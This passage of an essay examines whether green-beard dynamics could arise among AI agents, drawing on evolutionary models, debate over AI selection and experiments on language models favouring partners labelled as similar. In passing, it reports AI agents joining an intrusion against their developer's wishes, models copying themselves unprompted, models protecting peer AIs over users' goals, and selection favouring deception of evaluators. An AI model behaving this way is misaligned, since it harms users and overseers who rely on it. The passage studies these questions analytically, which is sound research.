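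Demand should favour help between copies that work for the same principal. Lo and Zhao give the example of roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at the same time on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. The agents shared findings, built on one another's results and reached a solution in about 88 hours. OpenAI lost nothing when an agent gave away a good idea, because every agent was working on the same problem.

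A common task can also unite agents against their developer's wishes. In 2026, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, as Lo and Zhao recount in a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026).

When copies have opposed principals, however, helping each other can lose the developer customers. If the buyer's agent in the earlier example gives information away to the seller's agent because both run on the same model, the model's customers gain 2 overall, but buyers who discover the leak may switch to another model. If buyers discover one leak in four, and each discovery costs the developer business worth 10, the expected loss of 2.5 per leak exceeds the gain of 2. Selection on the weights would then favour a model that refuses to help its own copies when they negotiate for the other side.

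### Shulman's superorganisms

Copies could work together across many tasks if they were loyal to the same cause. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour such groups among whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. In a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

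Shulman imagined saving an emulation at its most productive, starting a copy for each short task and deleting the copy afterward. He thought this might multiply productivity severalfold. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but one willing to sacrifice itself for the group would not. Exhaustive tests on copies of a saved state would reveal their loyalties, and deleting each copy after a limited time would keep its values from drifting.

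If anyone could add workers by renting computers, competition would lead owners to keep creating emulations until wages barely covered the rent. Even a modest advantage in productivity would then let one lineage outbid the others for computing power, so self-sacrificing groups would come to dominate an unregulated market.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He argued that teams and firms share values much more than nations do, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies would diverge as they adapted to different jobs, and a single version used for every job might be worse at each one. He thought property rights and contracts would provide most of the gains that Shulman described, but he accepted that copies trained for the same kind of work would coordinate a little more easily.

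Developers now routinely do part of what Shulman described, starting many instances from one set of weights and ending them when a task is over, without any instance having to volunteer. Whether the instances share a goal depends on what their training made them loyal to. A commenter on Hanson's post observed that copies that all put the individual first would have identical values but would not form a superorganism. Similarly, if every copy of a model puts its own principal first, copies with different principals can become opponents. Copies loyal to their developer, or to one another, could act as a group. Their loyalty would come from a common origin, so a signature that identified them would support kin recognition rather than a green-beard effect.

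### Would selection make AIs selfish?

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Companies and governments adopt whichever agents get the best results. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually do better and rivals will copy it.

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that made sacrifices for other AIs but not for humans would still count as selfish, because it would be helping agents that carry similar information.

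Hendrycks concludes that two of the processes that produce altruism in nature, kin selection and group selection, would unite AIs against humans. He expects kin selection to do this because AIs have far more in common with one another than with people. He expects the same of group selection because a group of AIs would do better without humans who added nothing to it.

In Hamilton's rule, relatedness concerns the gene that causes the behaviour. Hendrycks's argument from kinship is weaker than it looks because it treats relatedness as overall similarity, as in his remark that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs. Two AIs from rival developers may have similar architectures and have learned from much the same text, but one spreads its helping rule by helping the other only if the other has that rule too. The argument therefore works better for copies of one model, or for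 agents that share a helping rule and can detect it, than for AIs in general.

#### Breeding or natural selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's requirements but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and humans still decide which AI systems to develop and release. They add that domesticated animals are not always safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

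Hendrycks had already rejected the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, arguing that people's choices are often not really free. A company that declines to use the most effective agents loses business to one that uses them. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition, because customers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it is more opaque and has many more uses.

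Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that breeding can fail even while humans control it. Breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. The three also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and think this could lead to uncontrolled evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that such evolution is further off than they suggest. Hintze's findings support that view for now. A large model that copies its own weights produces only exact copies, teaching an offspring takes too many resources, and the computing power involved would make covert spread easy to detect.

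In 2026, people mostly select AI systems the way breeders select animals. A green beard could still spread, because breeders can select for a trait without knowing about it. For example, a customer might choose an agent again because it got good results, without knowing that other agents with the green beard had helped it and that it had given something away in return.

#### Cowen's demand for a model

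In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without an explicit model. He asked for a model in which people reproduce the AIs that please them, at least at first, and can use contracts to give AIs incentives, as employers do with employees.

Two models from 2026 include human influence over which AIs reproduce. In one, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris 2026), AIs design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's reproduction beyond what its real capability alone would produce, selection increases both capability and deception. He suggests judging AIs by objective measures of performance instead of human opinion. His model does not let AIs communicate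 or respond to one another's code, so it cannot contain a green beard.

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance can serve humans, which reduces its own reproduction, or devote all its resources to reproducing. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can stop many of them at once. Humans may then restore the instances that have served them. This can favour lineages in which some instances serve humans, because those lineages recover better. General benefits to humanity do not give a lineage this advantage, because rival lineages share in them.

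The result depends on how accurately humans direct their support, and Lo and Zhao compare this accuracy to relatedness in Hamilton's rule. In a simplified example, humans reward 70 per cent of the systems that serve them and mistakenly reward 30 per cent of those that do not. If the reward is 3 and serving humans costs 1, systems that serve humans average a net payoff of 1.1 and the others average 0.9. These figures match those in the first example of assortment, but here humans do the sorting.

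Lo and Zhao also show how the advantage can disappear. AI lineages may grow so numerous that human support is spread too thinly. People may stop making the effort to tell which systems deserve support, because they benefit when others do it. AI lineages may also become able to restore themselves, and if they can do this well enough, selection favours no service to humans even when humans direct their support perfectly. The model meets much of Cowen's demand, but it concerns service to humans and does not test whether AIs with a common mark would help one another.

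#### Altruists who exclude egoists

Another reply to Hendrycks is that natural selection could favour altruistic AIs if they could identify one another, perhaps by examining one another's source code. Altruists could then exclude egoists, and their groups would outcompete groups of egoists. Altruists would also have good reason to build successors with the same goals, so egoists would seldom arise within the group.

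In a keynote talk in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy, and that AIs that can read one another's minds might be almost unable to cheat one another. He expected cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions, including roughly equal power and a memory of past dealings.

Both arguments depend on a reliable way to expose falsebeards, which nobody yet has for large neural networks. Hendrycks's main concern would remain even if someone found one, because he expects AIs to cooperate with one another, and a group of AIs that could exclude egoists could also exclude humans.

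### Which conditions hold in 2026

Green-beard dynamics can arise in an evolving population of AI systems only if the mark and the helping rule spread together and help reaches other carriers of the rule.

| Condition | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems differ, and new ones resemble old ones | Holds for weights, training methods and agent designs |
| Successful systems get copied more | Holds, mainly through the choices of developers and customers |
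| Help between agents leads to more copies of the helping rule | Plausible when agents share a principal, doubtful when their principals are opposed |
| Agents can tell who carries the helping rule | Seldom holds, because most signatures identify an account or an operator |
| Anyone who copies the mark also copies the helping | Seldom holds, because principals can change instructions and keep the mark |

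AI systems in 2026 therefore meet the general requirements for selection much better than the specific requirements for a green beard. Copies working for one principal hardly need a mark, and agents with different principals rarely have a mark that is tied to helping.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess whether an AI deployment can evolve, as well as how capable its model is. Such an assessment could detect a green beard only if it also recorded which agents help one another and whether that help affects which designs people copy. A green beard could spread even if AIs did not reproduce on their own. Two companies could start one by installing the same wrapper, which would make their agents help any agent that has it. Other companies would have a reason to install it if the help their agents received was worth more than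 the help they gave and the checks they ran.

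## How language models treat partners marked as similar, AI or human

Companies would not have to install a helping rule if language models already helped partners they identified as similar to themselves. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether they do by telling models that a partner reasoned as they did, was the same model, belonged to their group or was human. The models could not check these statements, so each statement worked like a tag that any partner could carry.

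Without such information, current models rarely help. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once, whether or not they reason before answering.

### Similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If both players helped, each got 2 points, and if both refused, each got 1. If only one helped, the helper got nothing and the other got 3. These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with one point added to each.

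The prompt instructed each model to maximise its own points. It also gave a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, and stated that the other agent saw the same score. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each of eleven scores.

| Model | Response as the score rose from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from always refusing to always helping |
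| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Changed more gradually from always refusing to always helping |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always refusing to always helping |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Refused at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Helped 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, then fell back to 0 |
| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random, helping slightly more at high scores |

The six models that ended up always helping began to do so at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. In their written reasoning, they often treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice. Suppose a partner copies the model's choice with probability s and otherwise decides independently. Choosing to help then raises the partner's probability of helping by s, so helping is worthwhile if sb > c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the score has to exceed 50 per cent.

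This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with s in place of relatedness, but here the expected benefit goes to the model itself. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit so that the threshold fell to 20 per cent or less, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always helped once the score reached 10 to 30 per cent. In the original game, Gemini with its reasoning set to high switched to helping at exactly 50 per cent.

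Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, a player can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Causal decision theory rejects this because the player's choice does not cause the partner's. GPT-5.4 mini acted as causal decision theory recommends and refused to help even at a similarity score of 100 per cent. The models that helped did so without the causal link present in similarity-based program games, where one player's policy responds to a change in the other's.

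Another language model sorted the written reasoning into categories. Self-interest was an important consideration for every model, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Reasoning from the symmetry between the players became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of answers. The models therefore seem to have helped because they expected to benefit, not out of loyalty to similar partners. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces a model's answer, but the models' response to changed payoffs also supports this interpretation.

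#### Scores based on noise

The models were much worse at judging whether a score was useful. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told them which test the score came from. Some tests concerned moral choices or decision theory, but two were random die rolls and coin tosses. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to scores from the random tests much as they did to the others. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that these scores were useless, and even then DeepSeek helped about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent when a random test gave a score of 100. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also helped in some games when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

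A falsebeard could exploit such models by presenting any high score. Verification alone would not solve this problem, since a valid signature could confirm a real match on something irrelevant, such as a coin-tossing test.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to four sets of questions, then had the models play each other. The average payoff would be 1 if every model refused to help and 2 if every model helped. It was 1.73 with scores based on moral questions, but only 1.02 with scores based on a very difficult exam, where the models' answers differed widely. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's exam answers and explanations, the average rose to 1.62, although the answers were no more alike.

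The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma helped only at 0 per cent and Claude Haiku never helped. In a three-player game, only Gemini still helped at high rates once the score reached 60 per cent. If two partners each have an independent 50 per cent chance of copying a model's choice, both will copy it only a quarter of the time.

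### Playing against the same model

A model's name contains less information about its decisions than a good similarity score would. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models play when they believe they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. A model that contributed a point therefore lost 0.2 and gave the other player 0.8, as in a donation game. Because the rounds repeated, a model could also contribute to encourage its partner to contribute later.

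Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told the models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or, falsely, themselves. They also told each model to favour the common good, told it to favour its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination.

A second study used different wording and no longer asked the models for reasoning or reminded them every round whom they faced. The table shows how much more or less each model contributed per round when told it was playing itself.

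| Model | Both favour common good, study 1 | Both favour common good, study 2 | Both favour own payoff, study 1 | Both favour own payoff, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models with selfish instructions became more generous when told that they faced themselves, and models with public-spirited instructions became less generous. In the second, the differences were much smaller and several changed direction. The reminders may be part of the reason, because Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them in its reasoning, once noting that it had received its seventh reminder.

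Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. Sonnet 4, when instructed to favour the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if told it was playing copies of itself. Under selfish instructions, being told this led Qwen3 to contribute more and Llama 4 to contribute less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. A general tendency to help copies of one's own model should have raised contributions much more consistently.

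A better explanation is that the name affects what a model expects its partner to do. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, with seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. When a partner's choices correlated with the model's own, the model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. This is good evidence that the models were reasoning about similarity, because a preference for their own kind would have made them cooperate more with the copy.

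Results from a few models may not apply to others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) notes that earlier studies typically tested three to seven models from one or two companies. Such small samples make it hard to tell whether a behavior is common to language models in general or results from how particular companies train them.

### Group labels

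Social psychologists have known since the 1970s that people favour members of their own group even when experimenters assign the groups arbitrarily. Several studies have found the same in language models. Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that most of this effect disappears when the model has to give something up to help.

Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a record of what it gave and received. Each agent then made separate test decisions, some with the record and some without. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group's member minus the points it gave the other group's. The experiments covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, in about 4,400 simulated societies.

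In one version of the test, the agent had to give away all ten points, while in the other it could keep some for itself. The figures below cover five of the models.

| Model | Effect of label, giving is free | Effect of label, giving is costly | Further effect of the record, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
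| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Among the OpenAI models that responded strongly to the label, its median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving became costly. The behaviour the agents had seen from group members then mattered more than the label. Agents that had seen members of their own group favour one another were also more generous to newcomers with the same label.

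#### Copying the group

Chen then replaced the real records with invented ones, and the agents copied what the records showed their group doing. When the record showed everyone dividing points equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points for every model. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group too, by 0.8 to 9 points.

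GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in almost every ordinary game, so it had only equal splits to copy. When given an invented record in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 followed its group in favouring outsiders, but showed little favouritism towards its own group even when the record contained many examples of it.

In one invented record, each group generally favoured itself, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent, much like a falsebeard, and one outsider had been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy member of their own group. Some mid-sized models went back to slightly favouring their own group when the test displayed the labels. A visible track record can therefore help models detect a falsebeard, but only if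 they are capable of using it.

The agents' favouritism could also move to a new label. After a scripted change of group, agents running on 14 of the 15 language models gave more to strangers from their new group than to those from their old one. These labels work much like tags in tag-based cooperation, because they are useful only when agents that share a label tend to behave alike. But Chen's agents learned what a label meant by watching, whereas agents in most tag models inherit a fixed rule.

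The size of these effects depends on the prompt. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the record's effect on GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen makes the stronger claims only for nine models that showed favouritism under every wording.

#### Visible model families

Favouring a label can be harmful even when nobody has to give anything away. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five open-weight model families, that had to reach a common decision. In one game, three-quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In another, they had to agree repeatedly on whom to remove. Each agent sent its vote and a short message to two others every round, and the group succeeded or failed as a whole.

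When the agents could see one another's model families, they split into factions along family lines. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an exact match, the match between factions and labels was between 0.55 and 0.76 in the removal game with true family names. Without labels, it was between 0.02 and 0.08 across both games.

Del Giudice and colleagues then shuffled the names, so a Qwen model might appear to everyone as a Gemma model. The factions followed the false names, and in groups with equal numbers from each family, their match with the models' true families was only 0.03 to 0.13. Factions still formed when colours such as teal and coral replaced the names, so company reputations cannot explain the result.

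Labelled groups took 30 per cent more rounds on average and generated 55 per cent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. They were also less accurate on difficult science questions. The study covered only fairly small open-weight models, but the shuffled names are very strong evidence that the models were responding to a tag rather than to any real likeness.

An agent gave up nothing by agreeing with a peer in these games, so the games are closer to the stag hunt than to the donation game. The labels may simply have given agents an obvious way to choose whom to agree with. The results show that a tag can divide agents, but not that agents would make sacrifices for others with the same tag.

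#### Whose wrong answers models accept

Labels also affect whether models adopt other participants' answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine tasks and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the participants had no labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they switched when all seven participants were labelled as members of the model's own group or of another group.

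| Groups | Majority from model's own group | Majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Same and different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% (AI) | 11.8% (human) |

Neither the increase for the model's own family nor the decrease for humans was statistically significant. The meaningless colours had the largest overall effect, which would be strange if the models were estimating who was likely to be right. When one member of the other group gave the correct answer, models became more likely to follow their own group's wrong one, doing so 21.4 per cent of the time, which is even harder to justify.

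Reasoning removed most of the group effect. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to work through the question first, they accepted an unlabelled majority's wrong answer only 6.7 per cent of the time. They accepted it 8.1 per cent of the time from a majority of their own group and 5.6 per cent from a majority of another group, and neither rate differed significantly from the unlabelled one. Only the blue and green labels still had a small effect. By contrast, more reasoning made Gemini's response to similarity scores more precise. The group effect looks more like a habit that reasoning can override.

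### Humans as the other group

Human majorities were the exception in this experiment, since models did not significantly discount their answers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people. They add that models may have treated the unlabelled participants as human, which would also explain the lack of a difference.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, found a similar exception in how agents share points. They divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent choose among 13 ways of splitting points between two others, where giving one more always meant giving the other less. When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group under three sets of payoffs. When the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared and choices moved back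 towards the middle.

Favouritism could return, however, when the agents were unsure whether the others were human. Wang and colleagues propose that models have learned from human writing to favour their own group, and have also learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when they believe they are dealing with a person. This would explain both results, but the experiment measured only the agents' choices, not what caused them.

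The agents could not keep any points for themselves, so Chen's criticism of free giving applies here too. The favouritism between AI groups might have been much weaker if giving points had meant keeping fewer. It is also uncertain whether agents would then treat humans as fairly.

A model that treats humans fairly as a group may still favour AI in other ways. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models can put protecting another AI model ahead of the goals their users give them, without being told to.

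### Tags, habits and green beards

None of these experiments demonstrates a green-beard effect, because none of the marks was linked to helping. The researchers could give any label or score to any partner, as Del Giudice and colleagues did when they shuffled the names.

The similarity scores look most like a green beard, since a model that responds to them helps similar partners and refuses others. Kundu and colleagues did not test one-way gifts, which could show whether the resemblance is more than superficial.

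Chen tested whether models would give away points without getting anything back, and many did. However, they gave more to outsiders after seeing their own group do so. A green-beard rule would not produce this reversal, so copying others is a better explanation.

The response to labels alone looks like a habit learned from human text. It resembles a well-known human tendency, appears even when the labels are meaningless colours, and often weakens when models reason or have something to lose. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has compared these models with ones trained on text that lacked such favouritism. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no response to labels alone, so training can apparently produce models without the habit.

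A direct test for a green beard would give the model two partners that were equally similar to it, only one of which had a verified rule for helping others with the same rule. The model could give up something of its own to help each partner, but neither could return the help. If it helped only the partner with the rule, similarity and ordinary group loyalty could not explain the difference.

### How people treat partners marked as AI

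People also have to decide what to infer from a partner's AI label. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this with 975 participants. A selector could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates. The game tripled the investment, and the chosen candidate decided how much of the 30 points to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question.

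Each group had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bots running on GPT-4o. Selectors met new pairs of candidates in each round, so they could learn how humans and bots behaved in general but could not build a relationship with any one candidate.

In the first experiment, the selectors did not know which candidates were bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4, so a selector gained about 9 points by investing in a bot and little more than 1 by investing in a human. Yet selectors chose humans 45 per cent of the time and bots 41 per cent, which was not a significant difference. They could have done much better by choosing whoever wrote the longer reply, which would have identified a bot in about 95 per cent of the rounds that included one. Instead, they mistakenly attributed some of the bots' generosity to human candidates.

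In the second and third experiments, icons showed which candidates were bots. Selectors in the second avoided the bots at first, but the icons also let them track how each kind of candidate behaved, and over time they came to prefer the bots. The third, with twice as many rounds, broadly confirmed this, and human candidates hardly changed their behaviour in response to the competition.

The label was useful because the bots were consistent. They all ran on the same model, kept their promises more reliably than humans did and could not change their strategy during the experiment. Jiang and colleagues found that five other leading models behaved much like GPT-4o when given the same instructions. But a bot that a company had instructed to promise generously and return nothing would have had the same icon. People were learning what a tag meant, as Chen's agents did, and such a falsebeard could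 have exploited that.

An AI label made much less difference in a group game. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with one bot, which they described as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared account. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.5 and divided the total equally among the group. The bot either always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round.

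Earlier research had found that people usually cooperate less with AI partners than with human ones, so Mutzner and colleagues predicted lower contributions in groups with a labelled AI. Among 236 participants, they found no significant difference. People responded mainly to the group's contributions in the previous round and to their own earlier contributions. A further, unplanned test indicated that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. The label also made no detectable difference in a prisoner's dilemma that participants played afterwards.

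About 19 per cent of participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the main findings. The more important limit is that participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell whether the AI had been generous or selfish. They also could not reward or punish it without doing the same to the two other people in the group. Mutzner and colleagues suggest the label might matter again if people could see what the AI did. In the partner-selection game, people judged each candidate separately, and the label affected their choices from the start.

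## What the models predict for humans who cannot carry the mark

A human has no program for a partner to check. If AI agents helped only partners that could prove they followed the same helping rule, a person dealing with them directly would lack the mark. In green-beard models, bearers of the mark may ignore, outcompete or harm non-bearers, and each outcome requires different conditions.

### Ignored or outcompeted

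Bearers of a helping green beard ignore non-bearers. Non-bearers lose nothing directly, while each bearer gains p(b − c) on average from other bearers. Whether non-bearers end up worse off depends on whether the two groups compete for the same scarce resources.

Suppose 50 AI agents and 50 humans each earn 10 from their own work and meet at random, and the agents help only one another. With b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.5, each agent averages 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 and each human still averages 10. If the goods that both groups buy are plentiful, the humans are as well off as before.

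Now suppose everyone spends their earnings on electricity. Buyers share a fixed supply of 1,000 units in proportion to what they spend. If the agents did not help one another, everyone would get 10 units. Their help raises total spending to 1,050, so each agent gets about 10.5 units and each human about 9.5. The humans' share falls from 50 to 47.6 per cent, although no agent has done anything to them.

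The gap widens if agents use the electricity to run more copies. If each group's share of the electricity in one round determines its share of the population in the next, agents come to meet one another more often and gain more from helping. After ten rounds, the humans' share is about 24 per cent.

If the supply grows, humans can lose share and still get more electricity:

| Electricity supply | Humans' share | Humans' total |
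|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units, at the start | 50% | 500 |
| 1,000 units, after ten rounds | 24% | 239 |
| 2,000 units, after ten rounds | 24% | 477 |
| 3,000 units, after ten rounds | 24% | 716 |

Humans would keep what they started with only if the supply grew to about 2.1 times its original size. Growth can therefore keep people's homes warm, but it does not help them outbid agents for something in fixed supply, such as land in a particular city.

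### When harming outsiders pays

A green beard that harms only non-bearers spreads when d/a > (1 − p)/p, where p is the proportion of bearers in the population, a is the fitness a bearer loses by harming, and d is the fitness the victim loses.

| Share of bearers, p | Victim's loss per unit the harmer gives up, d/a |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 9 |
| 0.5 | more than 1 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.11 |

Selection can therefore more easily favour harm that also lowers the agent's own payoff as bearers become common. If an agent could lower a human's payoff by 3 by giving up 1 of its own, harming would become a winning strategy once bearers made up more than a quarter of the population.

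The threshold is lower if the same green beard also causes helping, because the gains from helping partly offset what bearers lose by harming. Gardner and West give a general condition that covers both behaviours. With b = 3 and c = 1 for helping, and d = 3 and a = 1 for harming, a green beard that causes both spreads once bearers exceed a sixth of the population.

But a bearer that helped other bearers and left outsiders alone would do better still. At p = 0.5, bearers that help bearers and harm outsiders average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a bearer that only helps averages 1. Harming is therefore likely to disappear unless something links it to the mark, or unless bearers also punish bearers that do not harm outsiders.

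#### What the condition assumes about competition

Gardner and West's condition depends only on shares of the population, so a loss to non-bearers helps the green beard as much as a gain to bearers. This is reasonable for bacteria competing for the same food but less so for humans and AI agents, because a company does not necessarily run more agents when a person becomes poorer.

Humans are also the agents' customers. Suppose each act of harm reduces the bearers' combined income by e, because the victim buys less from them. The condition becomes pd > (1 − p)(a + e). With a = 1 and d = 3, harming is no longer advantageous at p = 0.5 if e is at least 2. At p = 0.9, e must be at least 26. Being customers would therefore protect humans much less if most of the agents' dealings were with one another.

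The condition also applies only to harm that selection favours because of the mark. An agent may harm people for reasons that do not require a green beard, for instance because its principal told it to or because it benefits directly from the harm.

### Simulations of in-group favouritism

Green-beard models usually treat non-bearers as a single group that never helps anyone. In 2006, Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a simulation in which non-bearers have tags of their own. Kaznatcheev and Shultz, in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, describe the model and test which parts of it matter.

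The agents live on a grid whose opposite edges join up. Each has one of four tags and two inherited rules, one for neighbours with its own tag and one for neighbours with any other tag. There are four possible strategies:

| Strategy | Neighbours with the same tag | Neighbours with another tag |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Helps | Refuses |
| Humanitarian | Helps | Helps |
| Selfish | Refuses | Refuses |
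| Traitorous | Refuses | Helps |

In each cycle, a new agent with a random tag and strategy appears in an empty cell, and every agent then plays a prisoner's dilemma with each of its neighbours, up to four. An agent begins with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. In one version, each act of help lowers the giver's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the receiver's by 3. An agent that exchanges help with four neighbours therefore has a 20 per cent chance, while one that receives help from all four and gives none has 24 per cent. Offspring go into an empty cell next to their parent, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

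By the end of Hammond and Axelrod's runs, about three-quarters of the agents were ethnocentric, compared with the quarter expected by chance. The agents had no memory and could detect only a neighbour's tag.

The tags in this model do not cause the helping, and a shared tag is informative mainly because relatives live close together. By Gardner and West's definition, ethnocentrism in this model is therefore kin recognition, although Kaznatcheev and Shultz call ethnocentrism the human equivalent of the green-beard effect.

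#### Tags or nearby offspring?

To find out what produced the cooperation, Kaznatcheev and Shultz ran the model with and without tags, and with offspring placed either next to their parents or at random. They tried six benefit-to-cost ratios, from 1.5 to 4, and ran each combination 30 times, for 1,000 cycles each time.

Cooperation never took hold when offspring went to random cells, with or without tags. When offspring stayed near their parents, cooperation emerged both with and without tags and reached about the same peak. Helpers then often had other helpers as neighbours, so assortment occurred without any recognition.

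Tags became important after about 300 cycles, when the grid filled up and clusters of helpers began to run into clusters of selfish agents. Without tags, helpers at the boundary kept helping whoever was next to them, but with four tags, ethnocentric agents could refuse neighbours with different tags, which removed 12 of the 16 possible combinations of tag and strategy. The gap in cooperation between the versions with and without tags was more than 40 per cent when b/c was 2 and less than 10 per cent when b/c was 4.

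Humanitarians declined after the grid filled up. Kaznatcheev and Shultz think ethnocentric agents exploited them more than they suppressed them, by accepting help from humanitarians with other tags and giving nothing back. If AI agents followed the same rule, people who kept helping them regardless would be exploited in the same way.

AI agents have no fixed neighbours, so it is unclear which version of the model applies to them. Copies of one model working on the same project resemble offspring that stay near their parents. Agents that meet strangers on the open internet are closer to the random version, in which tags alone had no effect. In-group helping therefore seems more likely within a company's own systems than between unconnected agents online. Kaznatcheev also found in earlier work that ethnocentrism is not robust if telling groups apart takes more effort, as it would if agents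 had to verify a signature at each meeting.

Bausch (2014), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, also casts doubt on Hammond and Axelrod's result. Cooperation reached higher levels when Bausch removed groups from the model, and the original findings depended on the model's assumptions about geography. This is hard to reconcile with the large benefit of tags that Kaznatcheev and Shultz found at low b/c. In both studies, however, agents on a grid can cooperate without favouring their own group, so the three-quarters figure is weak evidence that favouritism is necessary.

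#### Withdrawing help from outsiders

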